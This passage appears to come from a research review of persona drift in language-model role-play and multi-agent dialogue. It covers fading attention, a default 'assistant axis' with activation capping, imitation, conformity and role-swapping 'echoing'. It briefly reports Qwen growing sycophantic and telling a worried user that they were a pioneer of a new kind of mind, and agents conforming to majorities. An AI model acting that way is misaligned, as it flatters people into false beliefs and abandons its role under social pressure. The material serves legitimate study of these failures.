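Reminders helped, though not in every case. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model also scored how well the customers fitted their profile, their goal and the conversation, and these scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Without reminders, the scores stayed steady but mediocre. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated D* for Llama 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama 70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

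A character can keep drifting while the divergence stays flat, because GPT-4.1 gets the same transcript as the tested model and the measure detects only drift that the two models don't share. If the soldier's stories make both models 90% likely to have the innkeeper pour without payment, D is 0, even though her persona prompt rules this out.

The conversations also differed in how often they repeated what the character's description said. A customer who wants to exchange a keyboard mentions it at nearly every turn, and the shop's questions keep bringing up the goal. Leins and colleagues point out that nothing in their later turns restated the student's persona. Gaston and Lestat drifted fastest under requests unrelated to their characters. Drift may therefore level off early when the conversation keeps repeating what the description says, and continue for much longer when it does not.

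If a character is falling back towards the default model, it can decline no further once the two behave alike. The ADHD characters had not reached that point after 28 turns. They still scored 14% of their scale, whereas the models with no persona prompt in the earlier experiment scored about 5% of theirs. Finding out where such a character settles would take a longer conversation, with the default model rated on the same questions at the same turns.

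## Why does behaviour move away from the description?

After 28 turns, the simulated student's persona prompt was still in the context, but most of the symptoms had faded. Researchers have proposed several causes, which are hard to tell apart because most of them predict that the character will end up sounding like an ordinary assistant. The most useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

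### Fading attention

A language model contains many small units called attention heads, which gather information from the context each time the model writes a token. A head gives every earlier token a score s for its relevance at that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of what those tokens represent. The weight of token j in a context of t tokens is:

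α(t, j) = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

The persona prompt's share of a head's attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

π(t) = Σ α(t, j), summed over the tokens of the prompt

If a head weighted all tokens equally, π(t) would be the prompt's share of the text, which is below 4% by turn 40 of the inn scene.

In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed that a falling π(t) contributes to drift. They had two copies of LLaMA-2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt from a set of 100. Every prompt came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the question was what one does in London as a tourist, and the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced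 its partner's message with the probe question and scored its answer.

Across 200 random pairs of prompts, the agent's scores fell as the conversation went on. The researchers also asked it the probe question that belonged to its partner's prompt, and those scores rose, so the agent was gradually adopting its partner's persona. It still drifted when the partner had no persona prompt. GPT-3.5 kept to its prompts better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Many of these "personas" were only rules about format or language, such as answering in exactly ten words, which a program can check more easily than a personality.

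Li and colleagues tracked the attention measure π(t) through 12 conversations. It stayed almost level while the agent wrote a reply, but had dropped sharply by the agent's next turn, after the partner had spoken. Equal weighting can't explain this pattern, because π(t) would then fall with every new token, whoever wrote it.

Their explanation is geometric. Picture each token as an arrow, with the arrows of the system prompt all inside a narrow cone. In a simplified model, the arrow for each new token is a weighted sum of earlier arrows, and all the weights are positive. A sum of this kind can't point outside the cone, just as mixing blues and greens never gives red. The agent's own words therefore stay close to the prompt. The partner's words bring in new directions and widen the cone, so the prompt's original cone takes up less of it. If the cone spans d₁ dimensions at first and d₂ later,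 the original cone's share of the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to:

ε^(d₂ − d₁)

Here ε is a number below 1 that sets how far an arrow may point outside the cone's own dimensions. If ε is 0.1, three extra dimensions make the share about a thousand times smaller.

The simplified model behind this argument has no feed-forward layers, which do much of a real model's computation, and it feeds its final state back in as the next token instead of choosing a word. The volume ratio is only an intuitive stand-in for π(t). One of the proofs also assumes that the partner's tokens point in random directions, though the real partner was a copy of the same model. Its guarantee that the cone fills the whole space holds only after more than four tokens per dimension. For the 70B model, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is more than 32,768 tokens, or over eight times its context window.

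Li and colleagues then tried to counteract the decline with a method they call split-softmax, which changes the weights after each head has computed them:

- weight on a prompt token: α × π^k / π
- weight on any other token: α × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The weights still add up to 1, and the setting k, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the adjustment. If the prompt's share is 0.04 and k is 0.5, its new share is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. Every prompt token then counts five times as much as before, and every other token about a sixth less.

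Split-softmax made the 70B model keep to its prompts better, but it lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore compared remedies at settings that lowered MMLU scores by the same amount. Overall, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages, though repetition worked better later in the conversation.

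None of this proves that fading attention causes drift. The researchers observed drift in the 70B model but measured attention in a single head of a 7B model, and they acknowledge that they showed only that the two occur together. The success of split-softmax doesn't prove causation either, because extra weight on the prompt should help against any competing influence.

### What attention explains, and what it doesn't

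*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how much of a prompt's effect remains inside a model as more text follows. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same text, so any difference in the models' internal activity had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size each time t grows tenfold. It shrank at the same rate whether the two prompts were unrelated sentences or sentences that differed by one word.

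Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to offset the growing length of the text. In the last layer of a model with 160 million parameters, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it concerns a trace in the model's activity, not a character's behaviour. In a small behavioural test, a model had to answer in French for eight turns while the user wrote in English. It answered in French in all eight turns in 78% of conversations without a boost, and in 91% with the stronger of two boosts that grew with length. With 32 conversations per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

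These results also count against part of the geometric argument. In a preliminary run, the trace of the prompt faded at about the same rate whether a person or the model had written the text after it, whereas according to Li and colleagues, the model's own words should cause almost no fading.

Xiang's fixed texts show the effect of length, but a character also has to deal with what the other characters say. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the effects of length and competing content with a memory task. A model read a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" somewhere in a long text and had to give the code at the end. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one model's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher. When the filler consisted of similar sentences, some with a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

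Under the attention formula, a few rival sentences can draw more attention away from the correct sentence than a long stretch of filler. Each item's share of the attention is its exp(s), where s is its attention score, divided by the total for all items. Suppose exp(s) is 100 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for each of 1,000 tokens of filler. The correct sentence then gets 100 / (100 + 10), or 91%, of the attention. If three rival sentences with a value of 100 each replaced the filler, it would get 100 / 400, or 25%. In Liu's five models, the attention left on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the length of the text explained 2% to 8%. These results may not carry over to personas, because the models had at most 3 billion parameters and looking up a code is much simpler than playing a person.

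If the same holds for characters, three earlier turns in which the innkeeper poured drinks without asking for coins would move her further from her description than forty turns about the weather. *ContextEcho* compared long programming sessions with meaningless filler of the same length. In one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like manner after the real history than after the filler, on a scale from 0 to 3. Length alone can't explain that difference, though this test used the default assistant rather than an assigned character. Assigned characters also drifted further while carrying out tasks than during interviews with the same number of tokens.

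The steady self-reports in the ADHD experiment don't fit a simple loss of information either, because the model could still use the description when answering a questionnaire about it. They are compatible with fading attention if the matching lines of the prompt get high attention scores during questions about forgetfulness but not during a chat about homework. The description would then have little influence unless the conversation related to it.

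Fading attention also doesn't explain why the agents in the 2024 experiment picked up their partners' personas. If the prompt had only lost influence, they should have behaved like ordinary assistants.

### The pull of the default

Other researchers start from the behaviour that characters fall back to. In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Lu and colleagues looked for the default assistant in the internal activity of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. While a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, with five different prompts for each role. They kept the replies in which the model took on the role and averaged the activations. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself, then subtracted:

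axis = average for the default assistant − average for all the roles

The result is a direction, or axis, in the space of the model's activations. A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model's activations during the reply resemble its activations as the assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard lie far from it.

Pushing the activations along this axis changes the model's behaviour. When Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

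Lu and colleagues then had other models act as users and talk to the default assistant for up to 15 turns. The assistant stayed within its usual range in conversations about programming and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. Users who revealed distress or pressed the assistant to describe its inner life moved it furthest. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The assistant's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the assistant was before.

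To limit the movement, the researchers set a lower bound on the axis, a method they call activation capping. With h for the activations, v for the axis and τ for the bound, the rule is:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

When v is scaled to length 1, h·v is the position on the axis. If the bound is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule raises the position by 3, to 5. A position of 7 does not change. The researchers set the bound at about the assistant's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

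This cap is poorly suited to writing a convincing villain. When Qwen was asked to play a broker of inside information with the cap in place, it accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused the requests.

Without the cap, the broker drifted towards the assistant's end, whereas the assistant had drifted away from it in the therapy conversations. The broker started far from that end. Questions about his background moved him further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, moved him closer. After enough of these requests he was within the assistant's range, and in half the runs he refused to help with a fake passport. This is a single conversation, but it agrees with the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that characters come to resemble the model without a persona, and lose fidelity sooner during everyday requests.

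One explanation could cover both drift towards the assistant and drift away from it. Each message may move the model towards the kind of speaker who would usually answer it. Gaston would then become more like an assistant when a user asks him for a recipe, because assistants usually handle such requests. The assistant would become less like itself when a user confides in it as they would in a close friend. On this view, the assistant is a strong default mainly because users so often ask for the things that assistants do.

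This account explains the simulated student's drift less well, because the student talked about school throughout. Nothing in that conversation required the model to act as an assistant, and a friend's questions about a difficult day should have kept the symptoms relevant. Gaston also became more like the default in interviews about himself, though more slowly. Characters therefore seem to drift somewhat towards the default even when the conversation suits them.

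If behaviour drifts because models tend to return to their default, characters that already resemble that default should hardly drift. Leins and colleagues left students with weak symptoms, and models with no persona prompt, out of their experiment because both change so little. But fading attention to the instructions would have the same effect, because the model would then behave as it does without them, so a return to the default doesn't show which explanation is right.

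Another limitation is that the axis measures only distance from the assistant. A character that changes from an innkeeper into a boastful soldier may stay equally far from the assistant throughout, and the axis would then show no drift.

### Imitation of the conversation so far

A model fits each new line to the text so far, so a long conversation can change a character in two ways. She may take on her partner's words and manner, or she may repeat something out of character that she said earlier. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) calls such interference from earlier errors and distractions "attention pollution". It distinguishes this from "dilution", in which a growing amount of irrelevant text surrounds the useful information.

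The agents that adopted their partners' prompts are the clearest case of the first kind, and Deborah, the character from West Virginia who repeated her partner's line about the parks of Duluth, is another. The labels that show who said each line may contribute to the problem. In Luo and Laban's software, each agent receives the conversation with its own lines always labelled as its own and its partner's lines labelled as the other speaker's. Luo and Laban say that this can reduce both drift and echoing, a failure in which an agent takes over its partner's role or words. The words and their order stay the same, so any improvement can't come from a shorter text.

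Ethan, who invented a job with a rescue charity and then kept building on it, is an example of the second kind. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examines the same tendency in ordinary assistants. The researchers had four models reply in real conversations with either the full history or a reduced version. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced equally good or better answers, and the typical answer was about a quarter shorter. With the full history, models tended to go over their earlier replies again. When one user asked for a different method of plotting data, the model carried over a setting from the old method that made the new code wrong.

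Huang and colleagues did not test personas, and removing a character's earlier lines could do more harm than good, because those lines also contain her voice and any details she has invented about herself. Xiang found that a trace of the prompt's language faded inside the model, but the generated text usually stayed in that language because each new sentence followed others written in it. In the same way, if an innkeeper is described as distrustful and her first ten replies fit that description, those replies could keep her distrustful.

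Imitation is therefore a better explanation for why a character repeats a mistake than for why a faithful character makes one in the first place. The simulated students showed their symptoms most clearly at the beginning. If the model had mainly copied the students' earlier lines, the symptoms should have persisted. The model may instead have copied the calm, orderly manner of the students' conversation partner, but no one has tested this by giving the same student a restless partner.

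### Agreeableness learned in post-training

People tend to prefer replies that are pleasant and agree with them, so post-training can teach a model to write that way. Leins and colleagues list this among the possible causes of drift. They cite research in which longer interactions made models more likely to agree with the user, and suggest that this tendency may move models away from characters who break social expectations.

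If this is right, characters should mostly drift from rude to kind, and not the reverse. The sarcastic and cold characters in the 100-turn conversations did become friendlier. The innkeeper would be especially likely to drift, because every guest wants her to be friendlier than her prompt allows.

The default assistant is friendly too, so a character who becomes kinder may simply be returning to the default. Lu and colleagues also took two models that had not gone through post-training and pushed them towards the assistant's end of the axis. These models then described themselves more often as friendly, kind and helpful. Post-training seems to build on helpful human characters that the model has already learned, so it can't be the only source of the assistant's agreeable manner.

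Giving in to a partner also does not always mean that a character is being kind or turning into the assistant. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. It agreed with the user more and more as it moved away from the assistant's end of the axis, and with the cap in place it stopped encouraging the belief.

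Agreeableness explains little of the simulated students' behaviour. Their partner in the first experiment expressed no opinions, so they had nothing to agree with, and a student can forget homework without being rude. Post-training also doesn't always reduce fidelity. Li and colleagues found that the 7B model gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention after training on human feedback than before.

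### Situations the description doesn't cover

The innkeeper's prompt covers coins and strangers, but not how she would comfort a crying child or explain a recipe. When a scene calls for something the prompt doesn't cover, the model has to base her reaction on something else, perhaps a stereotype of innkeepers, the recent conversation or its own default behaviour. A longer scene is likely to include more of these situations, so her behaviour could change over time even if every line of the prompt kept its full influence.

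The assistant itself may have this problem. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports the writer Nostalgebraist's argument that post-training never defines the assistant coherently, so the model fills the gaps in this sketchy fictional character with patterns from its training data. This would help explain why the assistant changes most in unusual conversations, such as those about its inner life.

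The evidence that gaps in the description cause assigned characters to drift is indirect. Drift during errands fits this explanation, since Gaston's description doesn't cover topics such as shortbread. But gaps can't explain drift from the prompt "Always reply in French", which applies to every message. Li and colleagues asked the same probe question at every round, and the average scores still fell. Gaps can account for some drift, but a complete description would not prevent all of it.

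### Experiments that would separate the causes

Suppose that after forty turns in the inn, a new stranger orders a drink and the innkeeper pours it without asking for coins. An experimenter could replay this moment many times, changing one thing about the scene each time:

| Change | Result | Cause it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the forty turns with neutral text of the same length | She still pours without asking | Fading attention through length alone |
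| Rewrite only her own earlier lines so that they fit her description | She asks for coins again | Imitation of her own lines |
| Rewrite only the other characters' lines, with the same events in a different manner | Her manner changes to match | Imitation of her partners |
| Keep the forty turns, but have the stranger ask about the robbery before ordering | She becomes distrustful at once | A pull that depends on the latest message |
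| Have the guests press her for a free drink in one version and never mention it in another | She gives in only when pressed | Agreeableness |

Fading attention could also explain the fourth result if the question about the robbery directed attention back to the prompt. With an open model, the experimenter could check this by measuring π(t) before and after the question and by boosting an equally long passage elsewhere in the context for comparison, as Xiang did.

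Testing for gaps in the description requires a different scene. The stranger could ask how to cook a stew, which the prompt doesn't mention. One innkeeper's prompt would get an extra sentence about how she answers cooking questions, and another's would get a sentence of the same length about the colour of her door. If the first innkeeper stays in character only when the subject is cooking, the missing sentence was the problem.

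The choice of character matters as much as the changes to the scene. Most experiments have used characters who are less agreeable or less orderly than the assistant, and for these characters several causes change behaviour in the same direction. A fawning courtier who talks to a rude soldier would make these causes easier to tell apart. A pull towards the default should make the courtier plainer and more moderate, agreeableness should keep him fawning, and imitation should make him rude.

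The causes may also interact. To test this, an experimenter could combine short or long stretches of neutral text with earlier lines that are either in or out of character. If the out-of-character lines change the innkeeper's behaviour only when the neutral text is long, then length weakens the description's effect and the model imitates the earlier lines instead.

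## How do characters change one another in conversation?

When two agents talk, each one's lines become part of the other's context, so a small shift in one character can change how the other responds, and those responses can make the original shift larger.

Suppose the soldier opens with his story of the bridge and adds that he has rarely seen such a well-kept inn. At turn 2, the innkeeper remarks that he must be tired, then asks who can vouch for him, as her persona prompt requires. The soldier's model is now responding to a kind remark, so at turn 3 he stops boasting, thanks her and admits that the road was hard. When the innkeeper's model writes turn 4, its context contains his thanks and her own kind remark, so another kind line is the most plausible continuation. She drops her rule about coins and tells him to sit by the fire and pay in the morning.

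How far a slip like this spreads depends on how strongly each character responds to the other. Suppose the kind remark at turn 2 departs from the innkeeper's usual manner by 1 unit, and each later line departs from its speaker's usual manner by g times as much as the line before. Turn 4 then departs by g², so the slip shrinks to a quarter of its original size if g is 0.5 and more than doubles if g is 1.5. Real models read the whole conversation rather than just the last line, so a slip can also affect lines many turns later.

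Luo and Laban print a conversation that went much the same way. One agent played a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning and wanted help. In its second line, the client asked its partner, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" The partner agreed that a budget could be really helpful. Ten turns later, the client told the partner "I'm here for you", and the partner thanked it. Luo and Laban suggest feedback between agents as one of three possible causes of such failures, but they did not test it separately. Characters can also drift without this feedback, since Gaston and Lestat drifted even though the user's messages came from a fixed list.

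### Borrowed words

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, tested a very short exchange in which one agent reads another's story before writing its own. They gave GPT-3.5 two persona prompts. The "creative" character was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" character was the opposite on all five traits. Each agent wrote a personal story of about 800 words, either alone or after reading one by a character of the other type. A program counted the words in 62 categories, such as anger and positive emotion, and a simple classifier used the counts to guess which prompt the writer had received.

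The classifier was right for 98.5% of the stories that characters wrote alone, but for only 66% of those they wrote after reading another story. The creative characters changed their language more, using more words for sadness and other negative emotions. Yet their self-reported scores on a personality questionnaire stayed the same.

The analytical characters' questionnaire scores did change, and they show why an experiment like this needs a control group. Before writing, these characters averaged 11 for agreeableness, on a scale that runs from 9 to 45. After reading an agreeable character's story and writing their own, they averaged 18. It looks as if the partner had made them more agreeable, until one sees that the analytical characters who wrote alone rose to 21:

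effect of the partner = change with a partner − change alone = 7 − 10 = −3

Writing a story had made these characters more agreeable, and reading the partner's story slightly reduced that effect.

Some of the change in word counts may also come from the topic, since someone who has just read about a quarrel may well write about one too.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, studied longer exchanges in which pairs of agents debated 100 topics, such as whether a universal language would be beneficial. Each agent's prompt set every Big Five trait to high or low and asked for a reply to the previous argument in under 50 words. GPT-4o debated with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B or a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters. Judged by word counts, GPT-4o's language matched its assigned level of agreeableness 68% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 65%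 with Llama and 52% with DeepSeek, which is close to chance.

GPT-4o may have adapted to its partner, but it also had worse material to answer, because the DeepSeek model followed its instructions poorly and sometimes repeated its prompt. Bhandari and colleagues did not have GPT-4o argue alone for comparison, and they analysed whole debates rather than successive turns. Their results show that a character's language can depend on its partner, but not that its language changed during the debate.

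They also had judge models guess each speaker's traits. Three of the judges recognised more than 90% of the speakers who were meant to be high in agreeableness, openness or conscientiousness, but did much worse with speakers who were meant to be low in them. This could happen if the judges called nearly everyone agreeable, or if the debating models played nearly every speaker as agreeable, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

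### Opinions that move without an argument

If the healer and the innkeeper argue about a guest and end up closer together, one may not have persuaded the other. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) give a reason for this doubt in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They wrote 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. In the main experiment, a third agent with the prompt "You are an American" joined each debate to show the model's own opinion. Before the debate and after each cycle of turns, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, outside the conversation.

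The third agent's ratings stayed steady, and the two partisans' ratings moved towards them. On three of the four topics, the model's own opinion was close to the Democratic one, so the Republican characters moved much further. Most of the change happened in the first cycle. The partisans moved in the same direction when the third agent was absent, so politeness towards it doesn't fully explain the shift.

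Two Republican characters who debated only each other also became more moderate, though neither had heard an opposing argument. In a comparable experiment with people in England, groups of like-minded voters became more polarised. The characters' opinions apparently moved towards the model's default, much as their personalities do.

To change the model's default opinions, Taubenfeld and colleagues then had a Republican character answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. When they repeated the debates with the original persona prompts, every character rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before. This is good evidence that the model's own opinions affect its characters, but weaker evidence about how conversation changes them, because training also shifted the characters' starting opinions.

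### Giving way to the group

In a larger group, a character can also give way because it is outnumbered. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, put five GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities into discussions about international relations. Each agent answered a survey question privately, discussed it with the others and then answered it privately again. The researchers kept only agents whose first answer fitted real survey data for their country. These are the results for groups that had instructions to debate and defend their views:

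| Private answers before the debate | Whose answers | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | Everyone | 15% |
| Four against one | The four | 31% |
| Four against one | The one | 46% |
| Three against two | The three | 31% |
| Three against two | The two | 44% |
| Five different answers | Everyone | 74% |

Of the lone dissenters, 46% changed their answer, and 88% of those who did ended up with the group's final answer. The 46% overstates the effect of being outnumbered, because some of the changes must come from the general instability of the answers. In the same groups, 31% of the majority also changed their answer, as did 15% of agents whose whole group had agreed from the start.

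In Solomon Asch's experiments on people, a single ally largely freed dissenters from the pressure to conform. Among the simulated agents, an ally made almost no difference (44% against 46%). Baltaji and colleagues suggest that each opinion influences an agent roughly in proportion to how often it comes up, because the other speakers' words are just more text in its context. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. If agents picked their final answer at random from the group's five original answers, 80% of lone dissenters would change, as would 80% of agents in groups with five different answers. The second prediction is close to the observed 74%, but the first is far too high, so the lone dissenters' own personas or first opinions still influenced them.

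An agent could give way to the others before anyone had spoken. The first speaker in a debate often stated an opinion different from its private one after only reading who the other participants were, and did so more often in groups with more varied opinions. Listing the guests in the innkeeper's prompt may therefore change the innkeeper's opening line.

A few agents also spoke as if they had a different nationality. Baltaji and colleagues searched for messages beginning with phrases like "As an Italian agent" from agents of some other nationality. These messages usually came just after someone had mentioned a country that nobody in the group represented. The paper's abstract says that instructions to debate made agents less constant than instructions to collaborate, but most of its figures suggest the opposite. Agents impersonated another nationality in about 0.5% of messages when collaborating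 and in 0.018% when debating. Answers that nobody in the group had given before made up 1.6% of final answers after collaboration and 1.1% after debate. The instructions to debate also told agents to stand firm, which may explain the difference.

These percentages are a poor guide to current models, but models newer than GPT-3.5 also conform. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tested several models on reasoning problems and found that how much they conformed depended on the model, the length of the interaction and the size of the majority. Giving agents more detailed personas and having them reflect on their answers showed promise as remedies. Giving way is a mistake on these problems because they have correct answers, but it may be the right behaviour for a timid character in a story.

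### Swapped roles

A character can keep its opinions but switch roles with the character it is talking to. Developers noticed this early in CAMEL, a system in which agents solve problems by playing roles (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, *CAMEL*, 2023). According to *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), a person assigns the two roles, a "user" agent sets tasks and an "assistant" agent carries them out. Sometimes the agents swapped roles, and the assistant began to give the orders.

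*Under the Surface* (2024) describes a simple way to detect when one agent takes over the other's role. The user agent was supposed to begin its messages with "Instruction:" and the assistant with "Solution:", so a program could check for the wrong label. The method misses a user agent that writes "Instruction:" and then solves the task itself. It also doesn't work for dialogue without labels, such as a scene at an inn.

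Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, measured the problem in ordinary language. A customer agent tried to book a hotel room, buy a car or buy industrial supplies, and another agent tried to sell. Each had its own goals and tools, and they shared only their messages. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations between 22 versions of the customer, including the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and three sellers. A judge model then looked for echoing, meaning any message that suited the partner's role better than the speaker's.

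In one car sale, the seller offered to add a backup camera for another $500. The customer replied that it could include the camera "for you" and keep the total at $35,000, and the seller accepted. In another conversation, a customer meant to buy battery cells instead sent the supplier a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

The rate of echoing ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model. Several conditions affected it:

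- **Task:** GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply purchases.
- **Side:** customers echoed more than sellers in all three settings.
- **Reasoning:** models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% without reasoning. More reasoning made no further difference.
- **Prompt:** telling the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's success helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with every version of the prompt.
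- **Relationship:** when the agents played a doctor and a patient, most models never echoed. The exceptions were GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15% to 18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%).

The measured rate of echoing depends on which model judges the conversations. On one sample, GPT-4o, the main judge, found echoing in 28% of conversations, and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a separate set of 150 conversations, so its comparisons between conditions are probably sound even if the true rates are higher.

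Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues see as a possible sign of fading attention. But the conversations lasted only about nine turns, and the seller confirms the deal at about turn 8, so the confirmation may be what triggers the echoing. In one hotel booking, the customer repeated the hotel's confirmation almost word for word and added "We look forward to welcoming you". An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the agents close a deal early and keep talking, or haggle for twenty turns before closing.

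Checking whether the agents completed their task would not reveal echoing. They completed 93% of their conversations, and the researchers searched only those for echoing. Echoing also doesn't always cost the customer money. The car buyer paid $1,000 less than the seller's price with the camera, and the hotel guest got a discount before it started talking like the staff. The harm is more obvious for an author, because an innkeeper who asks the soldier for a bed ruins the scene.

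### Which lines are mine?

Part of the confusion comes from how software presents a conversation to a model. Chat models receive each message with a label, usually "user" or "assistant", and post-training teaches them to write the next assistant message. This works well when a person talks to a model. When two models talk, the software should label each line "assistant" for the model that wrote it and "user" for the other model.

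If the software stores one labelled transcript and sends it to both agents, the labels are wrong for one of them. Suppose it labels the soldier "user" and the innkeeper "assistant". The soldier's model then receives the innkeeper's questions labelled as its own earlier replies, and the soldier's boasts labelled as someone else's. Its persona prompt assigns it the soldier's role, but the labels suggest that it should reply as the innkeeper.

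To prevent this, Luo and Laban's software stores only the name of the speaker and the words. It adds the labels afresh each time an agent is about to speak:

| Who wrote the line | Shared labels, sent to both | Labels for the innkeeper | Labels for the soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | User | Partner | Self |
| The innkeeper | Assistant | Self | Partner |

With more characters, the software can label each partner separately, so that the innkeeper's model can also distinguish the soldier from the healer.

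Luo and Laban compared the two methods in all nine client-responder pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human readers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with shared labels, depending on the pairing, and in none with separate labels. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with separate labels. Either the judge raised false alarms or the readers missed milder cases, but by both measures echoing became rarer in almost every pairing.

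Relabelling reduced gradual drift much less. When each model talked to a copy of itself, the average distance between a character's first and later answers to the probe questions fell by 0.006 to 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eight of the nine reductions were statistically significant. The labels seem to affect who a character thinks is speaking far more than whether its values and motives stay the same.

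Wrong labels probably don't explain all echoing, however. In the sales experiment, each agent kept its own version of the conversation, and the published code labels an agent's earlier messages as the assistant's. The labels were probably correct, yet some customers echoed in most of their conversations.

Labelling the other speaker "user" can mislead a model even when the label is correct, because post-training teaches models to help users. The customer was prompted with "You are a customer agent" and asked to book a room on behalf of a human, but the only "user" in the conversation was the hotel. One Gemini model playing the customer wrote in its private reasoning that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report back to the user. Another customer told the hotel that it had saved the offer and asked whether it could help with anything else, as a travel agent might say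 to a client. The judge may therefore have counted some confusion about whom the agent was talking to as taking over the hotel's role.

This doesn't account for the customer who offered to sell batteries or the patient who explained its own blood sugar readings to the doctor. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models much more practice at serving customers than at being customers, which would explain why customers echoed more than sellers did. Luo and Laban propose the same cause for clients who begin to give advice. If they are right, the innkeeper should be less likely to swap roles than her guests, because her job is to serve people.

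Shekkizhar and colleagues also required each agent to state its role in a separate field before writing its message. Echoing fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models they tested. They did not include Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had one of the highest echoing rates, so comparing this figure with the overall average overstates the drop.

Another attempt shows how readily an agent copies text that appears in its own earlier messages. The researchers added a reminder of the customer's role to the end of the customer's latest message in the stored history. The customer kept talking like hotel staff and repeated the reminder at the end of its reply.

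### Persuaded or out of character?

An author usually wants characters to affect one another, because a story is dull if the innkeeper never changes her mind about anyone, and a negotiation is no use as a simulation if nobody gives way. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore told their human reviewers not to count agreement or compromise as echoing. In one of their examples, a customer played by Claude Sonnet 4 objects to paying $170 for a room and then accepts $175 with breakfast included, but argues as a buyer throughout.

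Suppose the author adds to the innkeeper's prompt that she will trust anyone who proves who unbolted her back door. The soldier brings the proof, and she pours him a drink without asking for coins. The transcript fits the prompt, but she might have poured it anyway after so much friendly talk. To find out, the author can rerun the scene with the proof replaced by a story of the same length and warmth. If she still pours the drink, the proof did not persuade her.

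The author can also send in another stranger straight afterwards. The soldier's proof gives the innkeeper a reason to trust only him, so she should ask the newcomer for coins. If she pours for the newcomer too, she has lost her general distrust, even though she treated the soldier in character.

Asking a character a private question in a copy of the conversation, as Baltaji and colleagues' interviews suggest, also helps show when the character has conformed without being convinced. For example, the innkeeper might agree with the soldier in front of others but say in private that he is lying. This behaviour would suit a timid character, but not one who never flatters.

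Raters who don't know which character is speaking can score each of her lines for how well it fits her own description and how well it fits the soldier's. If her lines come to fit her description less and the soldier's more, she is becoming more like him. If they fit her description less but fit the soldier's no better than before, he may still have caused the change. To check, the author should run the same scene with a partner who speaks only in neutral, prepared lines and subtract any change that occurs there.

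## How much depends on which language model plays the character?

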